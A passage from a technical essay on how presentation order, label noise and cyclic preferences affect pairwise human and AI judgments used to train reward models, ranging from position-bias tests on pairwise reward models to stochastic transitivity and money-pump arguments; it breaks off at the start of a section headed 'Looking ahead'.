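Counting splits as ties loses information too. It hides which position won, so a researcher who keeps only the ties can't measure the average lean toward one position. It also treats a reversal like a judgment that the replies are equally good. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) separates these cases by reporting four outcomes: the same winner in both orders, a reversal, a tie in one order only, and a tie in both. In one set of tests where AI judges could answer "equal", only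 8.9% to 29.2% of pairs had the same winner in both orders, and another 8.6% to 27.1% had a tie in just one order.

The tie rule ignores how strong each verdict was. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) describes a method that scores each verdict from −2 to 2 and averages the scores from the two orders. If a judge finds A much better in one order and B slightly better in the other, the average is (2 − 1) / 2 = 0.5 in A's favour, whereas the tie rule gives zero. But an average of zero could come from two ties or from two strong, opposite verdicts. *What Proves You Wrong* lists the order-sensitive pairs separately because an average would hide them.

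### The wrong labels that balancing leaves behind

Balancing presentation order stops either reply from benefiting on average, but order can still decide individual judgments. Suppose a rater picks the first reply unless the second is better by more than 0.5 points. If two replies differ by 0.2, the rater always picks the first, so the worse reply wins half the time in balanced data. If they differ by 1, the better reply always wins. All the wrong labels are therefore on close pairs, and the reward model learns that the replies in those pairs are equally good.

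Order also affects noisy raters most on close pairs. With balanced data, however, a mild order effect adds few errors, because noise already causes most of them. If raters choose the first of two equal replies 60% of the time, they pick the worse of two replies whose scores differ by 0.5 in 38.2% of cases, compared with 37.8% without an order effect. A stronger order effect adds more errors, raising the rate from 18% to 27% when the order term and the score difference are both 1.5.

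#### An experiment with flipped labels

Wu's choice-blindness experiment showed that raters rarely notice when someone reverses their choice. Wu also tested how wrong labels affect reward models, by swapping the "chosen" and "rejected" labels on a random share of 160,800 pairs of replies from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human judgments. The two reward models were DeBERTa-v3-base, with 86 million parameters, and Gemma-2-2B, with 2 billion. Wu tested both on 8,552 pairs with their original labels.

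The reward margin is the average amount by which the chosen reply's score exceeds the rejected reply's. It halved when Wu flipped 16.3% of the labels for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma. Accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the chosen reply scores higher, barely changed. For DeBERTa, it fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels flipped, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%.

Random label flips can shrink a reward model's margin while leaving its accuracy nearly the same, because accuracy depends only on which reply scores higher. For example, if raters choose A over B 90% of the time, flipping 16.3% of the labels at random cuts the log-odds almost by half, from 2.20 to 1.21, but A still wins 77% of the time.

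Wu then used the reward models to choose the best of up to 64 replies to each of 200 prompts, and judged the chosen replies with the model trained on unflipped labels. A model trained with half its labels flipped chose no better than chance. The scores it gave its chosen replies still rose as it had more replies to choose from, so a developer relying on those scores would have wrongly concluded that the replies were improving.

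Reversing labels did more harm on close pairs than on clear ones. Wu reversed the labels on either the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins or the 30% with the largest. For DeBERTa, reversing the close pairs changed which reply scored higher in 40% of test pairs, while reversing the clear pairs changed it in 23%. Reversing a random half of all labels changed it in 44%.

Wu didn't vary display order in this experiment, so applying the results from artificial flips to order effects is an inference. As a rough guide, if swapping the replies changes the verdict on 20% of pairs, showing them in random order makes about half of those labels wrong, or 10% of all labels. With 10% of labels flipped, Wu's smaller model lost less than one point of accuracy. Order effects might do more harm than random flips because they concentrate on close pairs. But Wu's test on close pairs reversed every label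 in the group, which is harsher than a balanced order effect that would make those labels closer to random.

The comparison also fails when one kind of reply is usually shown first. Random flips shrink score differences without favouring any kind of reply, but this imbalance raises the scores of the kind usually shown first. Wu's accuracy figures are of little use for detecting that error, and a test set with the same imbalance could even hide it.

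### Reward models that read one reply or two

A standard reward model scores each reply separately and predicts whether A beats B from r(A) − r(B) alone. Its prediction therefore stays the same when the replies are swapped, even if its training data contained strong order effects. As a result, a swap test on the finished model can't detect that it learned to reward lists because lists appeared first in the training comparisons.

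Such a model can still react to order within a single text. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models on multiple-choice questions, moving the correct answer among the options. All the models showed a significant position bias, with deviations of 2% to 28% across positions.

AI judges that score one reply at a time have a related problem with the order of scores in their rubric, the list describing what each score means. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI judges with a 1-to-5 rubric, varying the order of the scores. Averaging over ten balanced orders, instead of ten repeats of the standard order, changed which of four candidates ranked first on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and dataset. Some of these changes may be broken ties, since repeating the standard order often gives the same whole-number score, while averaging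 over different orders gives finer scores. Scores averaged over randomly chosen orders agreed with human ratings about as well as those from balanced orders, with no detectable difference in 10 of 12 comparisons.

#### Swap tests on pairwise models

Some newer reward models read both replies together and choose the better one. This lets them compare details directly, but it also means that display order can affect the prediction. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested five such models on six benchmarks. They presented the replies in the original order, the reverse order and a random mixture of the two, and measured the gap between each model's highest and lowest accuracy. The table includes their own model, Rubric-ARM, which writes a rubric for each prompt and then judges both replies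 against it. PPE-IFEval is one of the instruction-following benchmarks.

| Model | Lowest accuracy on PPE-IFEval | Highest accuracy on PPE-IFEval | Average gap over six benchmarks (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRM-7B | 29.6% | 75.8% | 22.08 |
| RM-R1-7B (DeepSeek) | 51.0% | 54.7% | 6.15 |
| RM-R1-7B (Qwen) | 50.4% | 55.2% | 4.58 |
| Rubric-RM | 67.0% | 70.8% | 2.47 |
| Rubric-ARM | 70.8% | 71.8% | 1.27 |

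RRM-7B's accuracy changed by 46.2 points when the replies swapped places. It looked better than Rubric-ARM in one order and did much worse than chance in the other. With the orders mixed, its accuracy was 51.0%, barely better than chance on this benchmark.

A small gap is weaker evidence than a large one. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) also measures position bias by subtracting a model's accuracy after the swap from its accuracy before. Suppose the correct reply comes first in a share f of the original test pairs, and the model's accuracy is p when the correct reply comes first and q when it comes second. The difference is then

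(2f − 1)(p − q).

If the correct reply comes first exactly half the time, this is zero however large the order effect is. A model that always chose the first reply would score 50% in both orders and seem unbiased. By the same formula, RRM-7B's order effect on PPE-IFEval must be at least 46.2 points, because 2f − 1 can't exceed 1 in absolute value. Counting how often individual verdicts change after a swap can reveal an order effect even when the correct reply comes first half the time. *AesRM* (2026) reports that UniRM, a pairwise reward model, changed its preferred video after a swap in 29.89% of pairs on one benchmark and 10.44% on another.

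Xu, Liu and colleagues attribute much of Rubric-ARM's stability to training it on randomly ordered replies. This is plausible, but the models in the table differ in other ways. Rubric-RM also uses rubrics, and its average gap was only 1.2 points larger. Rubric-ARM's judge includes some randomness at inference time, which could account for part of such small gaps.

*Writing-Zero* (2025) reports that its pairwise reward model favoured the second reply after initial fine-tuning, but moved towards choosing each position half the time during reinforcement learning. The share of second replies it chose still varied from batch to batch, and this variation did not decline similarly until the researchers added a correction.

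Developers can also correct for order when they use a pairwise model to train a chatbot. In one method, Xu, Liu and colleagues compare each new reply with a reference reply in both orders. The new reply earns a reward of 1 if it wins twice, ½ if it wins once and 0 if it loses twice. This takes two calls to the pairwise model per reply. In another method, they train only on pairs with the same winner in both orders. Close pairs are the most likely to be removed.

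### Changing how raters judge

A developer could try to change how raters choose instead of correcting the data or the model. Lambert notes that little research exists on how subtle interface changes affect preference data. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) tested whether such changes could make people's choices fit the model that a learning algorithm assumes. They studied routes in a simple driving game, not chatbot replies, and didn't try to reduce order effects.

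In the game, each move subtracts one point, a coin adds one and reaching the destination adds 50. Participants learned these rules and then compared short sections of two routes. One model of preference, partial return, adds up the points within each section. Another, regret, measures how far the driver's decisions fall short of the best possible ones. Suppose both sections have three moves, but one picks up a coin while heading away from the destination and the other heads straight for the destination. The detour has a partial return of −2 and the direct route has −3, so partial return ranks the detour higher. Regret can rank the direct route higher because that route leaves the driver closer to the destination and its 50 points.

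The researchers tried three kinds of intervention:

- **Displaying the numbers.** Showing people each section's partial return or regret made their choices fit the corresponding model significantly better. This took about 40 participants per group, but it isn't practical in real data collection, where nobody knows the true rewards.
- **Training the raters.** Teaching people to calculate either quantity also worked, with ten participants per group. When they moved to a different game, the effect persisted for partial return but not for regret, perhaps because regret was more tiring to calculate.
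- **Changing the question.** The standard question was "Which path do you prefer?" Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved choices significantly towards partial return. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had a smaller effect in the direction of regret, which was not significant. Each group had nine participants.

Better agreement with the assumed model didn't always produce a better reward function. People trained to use partial return followed it closely, but the rewards learned from their choices led to comparatively poor driving. In a version of the game with random events, the researchers also tried to encourage a third model of preference by asking "Which path do you prefer to start with?", but the only significant shift was towards regret.

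One objection is that these interventions shape the preferences they are supposed to measure. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues respond that the interventions change how people express their preferences, not the underlying reward function. This defence is reasonable for the driving game, where the researchers taught everyone the points in advance, but much less convincing for chatbot replies. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that people often construct preferences while answering, especially on ambiguous or value-laden questions. If raters have no settled view of which political answer is better, the choice of question may partly determine the view they form. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) treat RLHF as both a survey and a form of content moderation, and argue that developers disclose too little about it for outsiders to scrutinise the values involved.

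The objection is weaker when an intervention targets only display order, since few people would defend preferring a reply because it is on the left. A developer could, for example, require raters to open both replies before choosing, and check for side effects by showing pairs in both orders with and without the requirement. Ideally, with the requirement, swapping the order would change fewer verdicts, and each reply's average win rate would stay about the same. A large shift in the averages would suggest that the requirement had also changed what raters value, although careful reading could legitimately cause such a shift.

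Order invariance alone is a poor target for training raters. Raters who always choose the shorter reply give the same verdict in either order, but a reward model fitted to their choices learns only to prefer short replies.

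## Are pairwise judgments consistent enough to form a ranking?

Showing every pair in both orders doesn't guarantee a ranking, because a rater's choices can still form a cycle. Cycles are easy to count but harder to explain, because display order, careless mistakes, competing criteria and disagreement between raters can all produce them.

### Counting cycles

Suppose a rater judges every pair among n options once. Any three options form a triple. If the rater chooses at random, a quarter of triples will be cyclic on average, which is the baseline in *Female mate choice in convict cichlids is transitive*, a study of fish. If w is the number of wins for each option, then

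cyclic triples = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − sum of w(w − 1)/2.

The first term counts all triples, and the second counts those that fit a ranking, because each such triple has exactly one option that beats the other two.

In 1940 Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith defined a coefficient of consistency, which is 1 minus the number of cyclic triples divided by the largest possible number. For n options, that maximum is (n³ − n)/24 if n is odd and (n³ − 4n)/24 if n is even. A coefficient of 1 means there are no cycles, but even random choices average above 0. With five options, coin flips produce an average of 2.5 cyclic triples out of a possible 5, for an average coefficient of 0.5. With ten options, the average coefficient is 0.25.

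The coefficient can also make judgments look less consistent than they are. Suppose A beats B and C, B beats C and D, C beats D, and D beats A. Two triples are cyclic, the most that four options allow, so the coefficient is 0. Yet reversing only the choice of D over A gives the ranking A, B, C, D. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) gives a more extreme case, in which shapes are numbered from 0 to 101 and a person prefers the larger number in every pair but one. Choosing 0 over 2 creates one cyclic triple, while choosing 0 over 101 creates 100.

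### Consistency in noisy choices

When a rater's choices vary from one occasion to the next, a test of consistency has to use probabilities. Suppose a rater chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects*, a study of how worms choose between odours, sets out three conditions on how often the rater chooses A over C. The last column applies them to a rater who chooses A over B 70% of the time and B over C 60% of the time.

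| Stochastic transitivity | How often A must beat C | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | At least half the time | At least 50% |
| Moderate | At least as often as the weaker of the two preferences | At least 60% |
| Strong | At least as often as the stronger of the two preferences | At least 70% |

If weak stochastic transitivity holds for every triple, majority choices form a ranking. The Bradley-Terry model is stricter than strong stochastic transitivity, since it requires exactly 78% here.

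Any model in which the probability of choosing one item over another rises with the difference between their fixed scores satisfies the strong condition. This includes the model with a constant order term if raters see each pair equally often in both orders, because the probability averaged over the two orders still rises with the score difference. Simple noise or a uniform lean towards one position therefore can't explain a real violation in balanced data. Such a violation doesn't rule out a ranking, which needs only the weak condition.

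### A cycle made by display order

Suppose a rater's true ranking is A, B, C. A researcher shows B before A, A before C and C before B, and the rater picks the first option each time. These choices form a cycle, although the rater's true preferences are transitive.

Swapping the order within each pair shows whether presentation order caused the cycle. If the rater still picks the first option in each pair, they now choose A over B, B over C and C over A, which reverses the cycle. No option has beaten another in both orders, so the choices give no evidence of a cyclic preference and don't reveal the true ranking.

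Noisier choices can reveal the ranking. Suppose A, B and C have scores of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the order term is 1.5.

| Pair | Better reply chosen when first | When second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 88% | 27% | 57% |
| B and C | 88% | 27% | 57% |
| A and C | 92% | 38% | 65% |

In the researcher's original design, raters would choose B over A 73% of the time, C over B 73% of the time and A over C 92% of the time. This cycle violates even weak stochastic transitivity. The rates averaged over both presentation orders give the correct ranking and satisfy strong stochastic transitivity.

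Counting cycles is an unreliable way to detect an order effect. If a rater always picks the first option shown and the display order is random, a quarter of triples will be cyclic on average, the same as if the rater flipped coins. If the researcher always shows options in alphabetical order, the same rater will produce no cycles and get a perfect consistency coefficient of 1, even without reading the options.

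### Random errors and competing criteria

Mistakes also create cycles. If a rater knows the true ranking but picks the wrong option with probability e in each judgment, a triple is cyclic with probability e(1 − e), or 9% when e is 10%. Such mistakes rarely recur on the same pair, so taking the majority of several judgments per pair removes most of these cycles.

Repetition doesn't help when a rater weighs several criteria and lets the majority of them decide. Suppose three replies rank as follows.

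| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A | B | C |
| Brevity | B | C | A |
| Tone | C | A | B |

A judge who prefers whichever reply is better on more criteria will form a cycle if A beats B on accuracy and tone, B beats C on accuracy and brevity, and C beats A on brevity and tone. The cycle will remain when the judgments are repeated and when the order of the replies is swapped. In 1954 the mathematician Kenneth May explained cycles in one person's preferences as a kind of vote among criteria. *Transitivity in health utility measurement* describes an experiment based on the same idea, in which students chose between health prospects that differed in risk of immediate death, years of life gained and number of days with migraine.

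In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky tried to produce cycles with only two criteria. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, list the gambles:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| A | 7/24 | $5.00 |
| B | 8/24 | $4.75 |
| C | 9/24 | $4.50 |
| D | 10/24 | $4.25 |
| E | 11/24 | $4.00 |

Neighbouring gambles have almost the same chance of winning, so a person might ignore that difference and take the larger prize, choosing A over B, B over C, C over D and D over E. Between A and E the difference in chances is too large to ignore, and the same person might choose E. These choices form a cycle, even though the person has applied the same rule each time without error. Tversky called this rule a lexicographic semiorder. The chooser compares the most important attribute first, and considers the next one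 only if the first difference falls below a threshold.

Tversky screened 18 volunteers and kept eight who seemed prone to cycles. These eight judged each of the ten pairs of gambles 20 times, with other gambles in between so that they would not just remember their answers. Tversky counted a gamble as preferred if a person chose it most of the time, so the experiment tested weak stochastic transitivity. He concluded that individuals could violate it. In 1985 Iverson and Falmagne reanalysed the data with a more suitable statistical test and found only one significant violation.

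### Do people have cyclic preferences or changing ones?

Regenwetter and colleagues argue that a clear violation of weak stochastic transitivity wouldn't prove that anyone has a cyclic preference. They describe an academic adviser who meets a student three times a week and always picks the nearer of two meeting places. On Mondays the adviser teaches near A, and the places rank A, B, C by distance. On Wednesdays they rank B, C, A, and on Fridays C, A, B. Over many weeks, the adviser chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. The totals form a cycle even though the adviser has a consistent ranking each day.

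They therefore test whether a person's choices could come from a changing mix of rankings. For every three options, such a mix requires

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1.

If A ranks above B 90% of the time and B ranks above C 90% of the time, both must be true at least 80% of the time, so A must rank above C at least that often. Someone who chose A over C only 70% of the time would fail this test but pass the weak one. The adviser only just passes, because 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. With up to five options, choice probabilities that pass this test for every triple always fit some mix of rankings.

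In one experiment, 18 unscreened students judged three sets of five gambles. One set updated Tversky's prizes for inflation, another gave every gamble the same average payout, and the third offered prizes such as coffees and movie rentals. Each student judged every pair 20 times, with the sides of the screen randomised. Of the 54 resulting sets of choices, a mix of rankings could explain 23 exactly. Only two deviated significantly, both from the same student, and a test with a 5% false-positive rate would flag about that many by chance. In simulations, the test rejected 77% of randomly generated patterns that no mix of rankings could explain.

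The result is good evidence that strong cycles are rare, even with gambles designed to cause them. It is weaker evidence that people had preferences worth ranking. If the gambles are randomly assigned to sides, a student who always picked the left-hand one would choose each option half the time and pass easily, because 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 is only 0.5. One set of choices that passed contained 55 cyclic triples out of 200, slightly more than coin flips would produce on average. A person who followed a cycle half the time and its reverse the other half would also pass, and Regenwetter and colleagues accept that a mixture of cyclic preferences might fit their data.

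Researchers still dispute Tversky's finding. *Risky decision making* reports that later studies failed to reproduce the pattern, but Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, reviewed six replications and found that many individuals violated weak stochastic transitivity in predictable ways. Both sides could be partly right, because someone whose preferences change can violate weak stochastic transitivity without having cyclic preferences at any one time. This distinction matters less to someone who needs one ranking than to a psychologist, because majority choices that form a cycle don't give a ranking, whatever produced them.

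### When raters disagree

The same cycle can arise with three raters instead of the adviser's three days. If they rank the replies A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox of majority voting in 1785. Collecting more judgments from the same raters or swapping the order of the replies won't remove the cycle. Ranking each rater's choices separately reveals the cause, but requires enough judgments from each rater.

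If three raters rank three replies at random, their majority preferences form a cycle only 5.6% of the time. The risk grows with the number of replies, and Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that with three or more raters it approaches certainty, even if some replies are more popular than others. The proof assumes that raters draw their rankings independently from a particular model. It also describes what happens as the list of replies gets very long, and a developer usually compares far fewer, such as four replies to a prompt.

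### Cycles in the choices of AI judges

Cycles are much better documented for AI judges than for people. In *Voting with the Graph*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had several models compare all pairs within sets of four replies. The share of sets containing a cycle ranged from 5.0% for GPT-5.2 to 8.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2, compared with 62% expected from coin flips.

They attribute these cycles mainly to random error, and very little error would be enough to produce them. If every judgment had a 2% chance of being wrong, 5.8% of sets would contain a cycle, and at 3%, 8.6% would. However, their noise model assumes that random error is the main cause, and they acknowledge that replies with different strengths could cause genuine cycles. They also distinguish random errors, which break transitivity, from systematic ones such as favouring long answers, which don't. An order effect doesn't fit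 this division, because a steady preference for the first reply is systematic and can still create cycles.

A low cycle rate also doesn't show that a judge is good. With one set of instructions, the AI judge in their experiments agreed with the reference answers 85.7% of the time and produced cycles in 6.7% of sets. With more cautious instructions, the judge declared more ties, which left fewer decided pairs to form cycles. The cycle rate fell to 2.3%, but accuracy also fell, to 76.8%.

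Some cycles remain after researchers balance the display order. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) reports an intransitivity rate of 10.8% for Llama 3 8B with the order varied. Song and colleagues tested 20 language models on Tversky's gambles and similar ones, averaging over both orders. They read each model's choice probabilities directly instead of sampling its answers, so sampling noise can't explain the cycles. Of 6,000 triples, 330 (5.5%) were cyclic. In 222 of these, the model favoured the larger prize between similar gambles and the better chance between dissimilar ones, as Tversky's rule predicts. In the other 108, it did the opposite. This suggests a tendency towards Tversky's pattern, but the tendency is uneven across models, with Qwen 3 30B alone accounting for 54 of the 222.

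In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested whether noise could explain inconsistent choices. Seven language models repeatedly compared 50 jokes, 50 US cities by population, 50 isotopes by half-life, and 50 kinds of people whom a runaway car might hit. In every model and task, violations of strong stochastic transitivity were larger than any single ranking with independent noise would produce. This held even among choices made with the same instructions and display order. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

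They then fitted a model in which each answer comes either from one of up to five rankings or from a coin flip. In most cases it predicted held-out choices at least as well as a single ranking did, with the largest gains on half-lives and the runaway car. A mix of rankings need not reflect a mix of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third by population in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one, which looks like confusion about one city. A mix of rankings also doesn't explain every failure of the test for simple noise. Gemma 4 31B's choices failed it on the car dilemmas, where only one ranking was needed.

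These results weaken the case for treating every cycle as random error. However, they concern jokes, facts and moral dilemmas, and don't show what caused the cycles among chatbot replies in *Voting with the Graph*. Many of the violations may also be harmless for ranking, because a model's majority choices can form a perfect order even when they break the strong condition.

### The missing rate for human raters

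No study appears to have published a reliable cycle rate for people judging AI outputs. Measuring one requires the same rater to judge all three pairs among three replies, but preference datasets often contain only one judgment per pair, with the pairs divided among many raters.

*LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) contains 1.3 million human preferences between long answers, but it tests the transitivity of AI judges, not people. One of its main sources infers preferences from votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange, counting a comment as preferred if it has a higher score than an older one. Preferences derived from a single set of scores can't form a cycle, so a low rate of cycles in such data wouldn't be evidence that people judge consistently.

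Other work is related but doesn't measure cycles. Ghafouri and colleagues found that typical raters in two datasets routinely scored similar prompts inconsistently, but inconsistent scores don't necessarily produce cycles. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) describes several hundred cyclic examples that its researchers built by switching criteria, so that A beats B on honesty, B beats C on helpfulness and C beats A on honesty. These examples are useful for testing software, but they don't show how often raters switch criteria this way.

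A good measurement would be small and fairly cheap. Each rater would judge all three pairs in both orders and repeat some judgments in the same order, which would distinguish cycles caused by display order from those caused by random errors. Analysing each rater separately would avoid mistaking disagreement between raters for inconsistency.

### Ranking with the fewest reversals

A researcher who has cyclic data and needs a ranking can choose the one that contradicts the fewest judgments. In the example with four replies, A beat B and C, B beat C and D, C beat D, and D beat A. A and B have two wins each, and C and D have one each, so counting wins leaves two ties. The ranking A, B, C, D contradicts only the judgment of D over A, and every other ranking contradicts at least two judgments.

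In a cycle of three, three different rankings each require reversing one judgment, so minimizing reversals doesn't identify a single best ranking. Repeated judgments can break the tie. Suppose ten raters judge each pair, and choose A over B by 8 to 2, B over C by 7 to 3, and C over A by 6 to 4. The ranking A, B, C contradicts 2 + 3 + 6 = 11 votes, fewer than any of the other five rankings. The ranking that contradicts the fewest votes is called the Kemeny ranking.

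Other methods can give a different ranking. Counting votes gives A 12 and B and C 9 each, a tie for second place. Singh and Davidov (2024), in *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data*, instead split preferences into a part that scores can explain and a part made up of cycles. Splitting the log-odds in this example that way gives C a score only 0.03 above B's. All three methods rank A first, but the data don't determine the order of B and C.

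Finding the ranking that contradicts the fewest judgments is easy for a handful of replies, since eight replies have only 40,320 possible rankings, but it becomes impractical for long lists. Liu, Zhang and colleagues use a shortcut that puts unbeaten replies at the top and winless ones at the bottom, then repeatedly picks the reply with the most wins minus losses among those left. They then drop the judgments that contradict this order. In simulations with random errors, 85% of the dropped judgments were wrong, compared with 20% of all judgments. A chatbot trained on the cleaned judgments scored 52.9% on a benchmark, against 51.6% for one trained on raw win rates. Results varied by about a point between runs, so the gain is small.

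Choosing the ranking that requires the fewest reversals works when most judgments are right and the errors are scattered. An order effect can break both conditions. In the cycle made by display order, the rater chose B over A, C over B and A over C, although the true ranking was A, B, C. Reversing one judgment can give A, C, B; B, A, C; or C, B, A, the last of which is the true ranking backwards. The true ranking requires two reversals, so the method can't select it. Researchers should therefore balance the display order before they look for the fewest reversals.

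## Can order-sensitive preferences be exploited by a money pump?

Cyclic choices make it hard for a researcher to rank the options, and the money-pump argument aims to show that cyclic preferences also harm the agent who has them. A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it with the option it started with and less money. The standard version needs three options, but an order effect can create a money pump with only two.

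### The classic pump with three options

Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955), in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*, gave an example they credited to Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation. A department head offers Mr S. three jobs: full professor at $5,000 a year, associate professor at $5,500 or assistant professor at $6,000. Mr S. prefers full to associate professor because the higher rank outweighs $500 of salary, and associate to assistant for the same reason. But he prefers assistant to full professor because $1,000 outweighs the difference in rank.

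Suppose that Mr S. starts as an assistant professor and the department head charges $25 for each change.

| Trade | Why Mr S. accepts | Total paid |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant to associate | Higher rank for $500 less | $25 |
| Associate to full | Higher rank for $500 less | $50 |
| Full to assistant | $1,000 more salary | $75 |

Mr S. now has the job he started with and $75 less. The department head has given up nothing and can begin again.

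The example assumes that a person who strictly prefers one option to another will pay at least a little to get it. Gustafsson (2022) treats this willingness as a requirement of rationality in *Money-Pump Arguments*, a book defending arguments of this kind. The payment can be anything the person would rather keep.

Davidson and colleagues also raised an objection to Mr S.'s preferences that doesn't depend on trades. Whichever of the three jobs he chose, he would prefer another, so he couldn't make a rational choice.

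### A pump with two options

The usual definition of strict preference rules out preferring A to B and B to A at the same time. But someone sensitive to order can choose A over B in one presentation order and B over A in the other, and a series of trades can present the options in each order in turn.

Suppose an agent values A at $1.00 and B at $1.20, but adds 50 cents to whichever option is newly offered. It starts with B, and each swap costs 10 cents.

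| Agent holds | New offer | Value of holding | Value of offer, with bonus and after fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | A | $1.20 | $1.00 + $0.50 − $0.10 = $1.40 |
| A | B | $1.00 | $1.20 + $0.50 − $0.10 = $1.60 |

The agent accepts both trades and ends with B and 20 cents less. It loses money because the bonus disappears once a trade is complete. A seemed worth $1.50 when offered but is worth only $1.00 once the agent owns it.

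More generally, let g be the amount by which B is worth more than A, b the bonus for a new offer, and t the fee. The agent gives up B for A only if

b > g + t.

If the agent pays to swap B for A, it will also pay to get B back, because B is worth more. In the example, the agent makes the first swap because the 50-cent bonus exceeds the 30-cent difference in value. If B were worth $1.60, the difference would be 60 cents, and the agent would refuse to swap B for A even for free. The pump therefore works on pairs that are close in value, which are also the pairs where order changes the most choices.

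An exploiter who knew these values could charge almost 30 cents for the first swap (b − g) and almost 70 cents for the second (b + g). The gap cancels, so the limit for a round trip is 2b, or $1. In a loop of n options, the differences in value cancel in the same way and the limit is n × b, provided that no single step down in value exceeds the bonus.

An exploiter can also use a longer loop when two options differ too much in value for a direct swap. If B is worth $1.60, the agent won't trade it directly for A. But if the exploiter also has an option C worth $1.30, the agent will pay 10 cents to swap B for C, another 10 cents to swap C for A, and a third 10 cents to get B back.

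### Order effects that no one can pump

Under the rule that Rubinstein and Salant call successive choice, the bonus goes instead to the current favourite, which here is the option the agent already holds. The agent swaps only if the new option is worth more than the current one plus the bonus and any fee. Every swap therefore leaves the agent better off, even after the fee. A series of swaps can't lead back to the starting option, because the value of what the agent holds rises each time.

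This agent can still lose from an order effect, but only by missing good trades. With the same values and a 50-cent bonus for the current holding, an agent that holds A counts it as worth $1.50 and refuses to swap it for B, even at no charge, so it loses 20 cents once. An agent that starts with B keeps it and loses nothing.

People may choose this way when they see products one after another. Rubinstein and Salant describe an experiment by Wendy Liu and Itamar Simonson. Participants saw two products and kept one as a possible choice, then in each of the next eight rounds could replace it with a new product. Among participants who bought their final choice, about 14% bought the first product and 18% the second. If order had no effect, each would be expected to get 10%. A bonus for the current holding would help early products, but participants may also have examined the first few more closely.

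A person whose preferences depend on what they already have can still be money-pumped. In *On the theory of reference-dependent preferences*, Munro and Sugden let preferences vary with a reference point, such as current possessions. Preferences satisfy conventional assumptions at any fixed reference point, but the theory needs an extra condition to rule out cycles of pairwise choice. For example, the agent that favours new offers ranks A above B while it holds B, and B above A while it holds A. Each ranking is consistent, and the cycle appears only when trades change which item the agent holds.

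#### Ties

If order only breaks exact ties, an agent may swap options repeatedly but won't pay to do so. Suppose A and B are exactly tied and the agent takes whichever is newly offered. It will swap them back and forth indefinitely for free, but it will refuse if a swap costs one cent, because the fee makes the new option worse than the old one. In Rubinstein and Salant's ranking with ties, order only breaks exact ties.

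Two other patterns can look like ties and still allow a pump. The first is intransitive indifference. The coffee drinker who can't taste a single grain of sugar would accept 999 free swaps from the first cup to the last, then pay to get the first cup back. Davidson and colleagues used a similar chain of equal swaps to argue that rational indifference must be transitive.

The other is a pair of options that the agent can't compare. Gustafsson distinguishes this from indifference by supposing that making one option slightly worse doesn't make the agent prefer the other. Someone who can't compare A with B may also be unable to compare B with A minus a dollar. They could then swap A for B and pay a dollar to swap back, without ever choosing an option they considered worse than the one they gave up. An exploiter can't count on this, because the person might keep B, and then the exploiter has only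 traded B for A. But the exploiter avoids that risk if the person always takes whatever is newly offered.

A small payment could help show which of these patterns a rater fits, much as slightly improving one reply does.

### What an exploiter needs

The exploiter must be able to put each new offer in the position the agent favours. If the agent favours whichever option appears first, the exploiter has to show the new offer first. If the agent's current holding always appears first, the same order effect favours keeping it, which protects the agent.

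When choices are noisy, display order affects how quickly the agent loses money. In the earlier example, raters choose A over B 80% of the time when A comes first and 60% of the time when it comes second. Suppose one of these raters is repeatedly offered trades between A and B, for a fee too small to affect any choice. If the rater swaps B for A with probability p and A for B with probability q, the long-run number of swaps per offer is 2pq/(p + q).

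| Display | Swaps B for A | Swaps A for B | Fees per 100 offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| New offer first | 80% | 40% | 53 |
| Current holding first | 60% | 20% | 30 |
| No order effect | 70% | 30% | 42 |

The last row describes a rater who chooses A 70% of the time in either order. This rater also pays many fees, so random noise can cost money without any order effect. Controlling the display raises the loss from 30 fees to 53.

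A money pump also requires repeated, binding trades, in which the agent gives up what it holds, pays a fee and then faces another offer. A rater who labels data makes no such trades, because the rater owns neither reply, pays nothing for the preferred one, and moves on to another pair. Someone who always picks the reply on the left earns the same wage as a careful rater, and any harm falls on the people who use the labels. Whether a money pump could exploit a model trained on those labels is a separate question.

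Gustafsson doesn't think it matters how likely a money pump is, because whether preferences are rational shouldn't depend on whether someone happens to meet an exploiter. That is a reasonable position on rationality, but how much money people actually lose is a separate question.

### Can the agent escape?

#### Looking ahead

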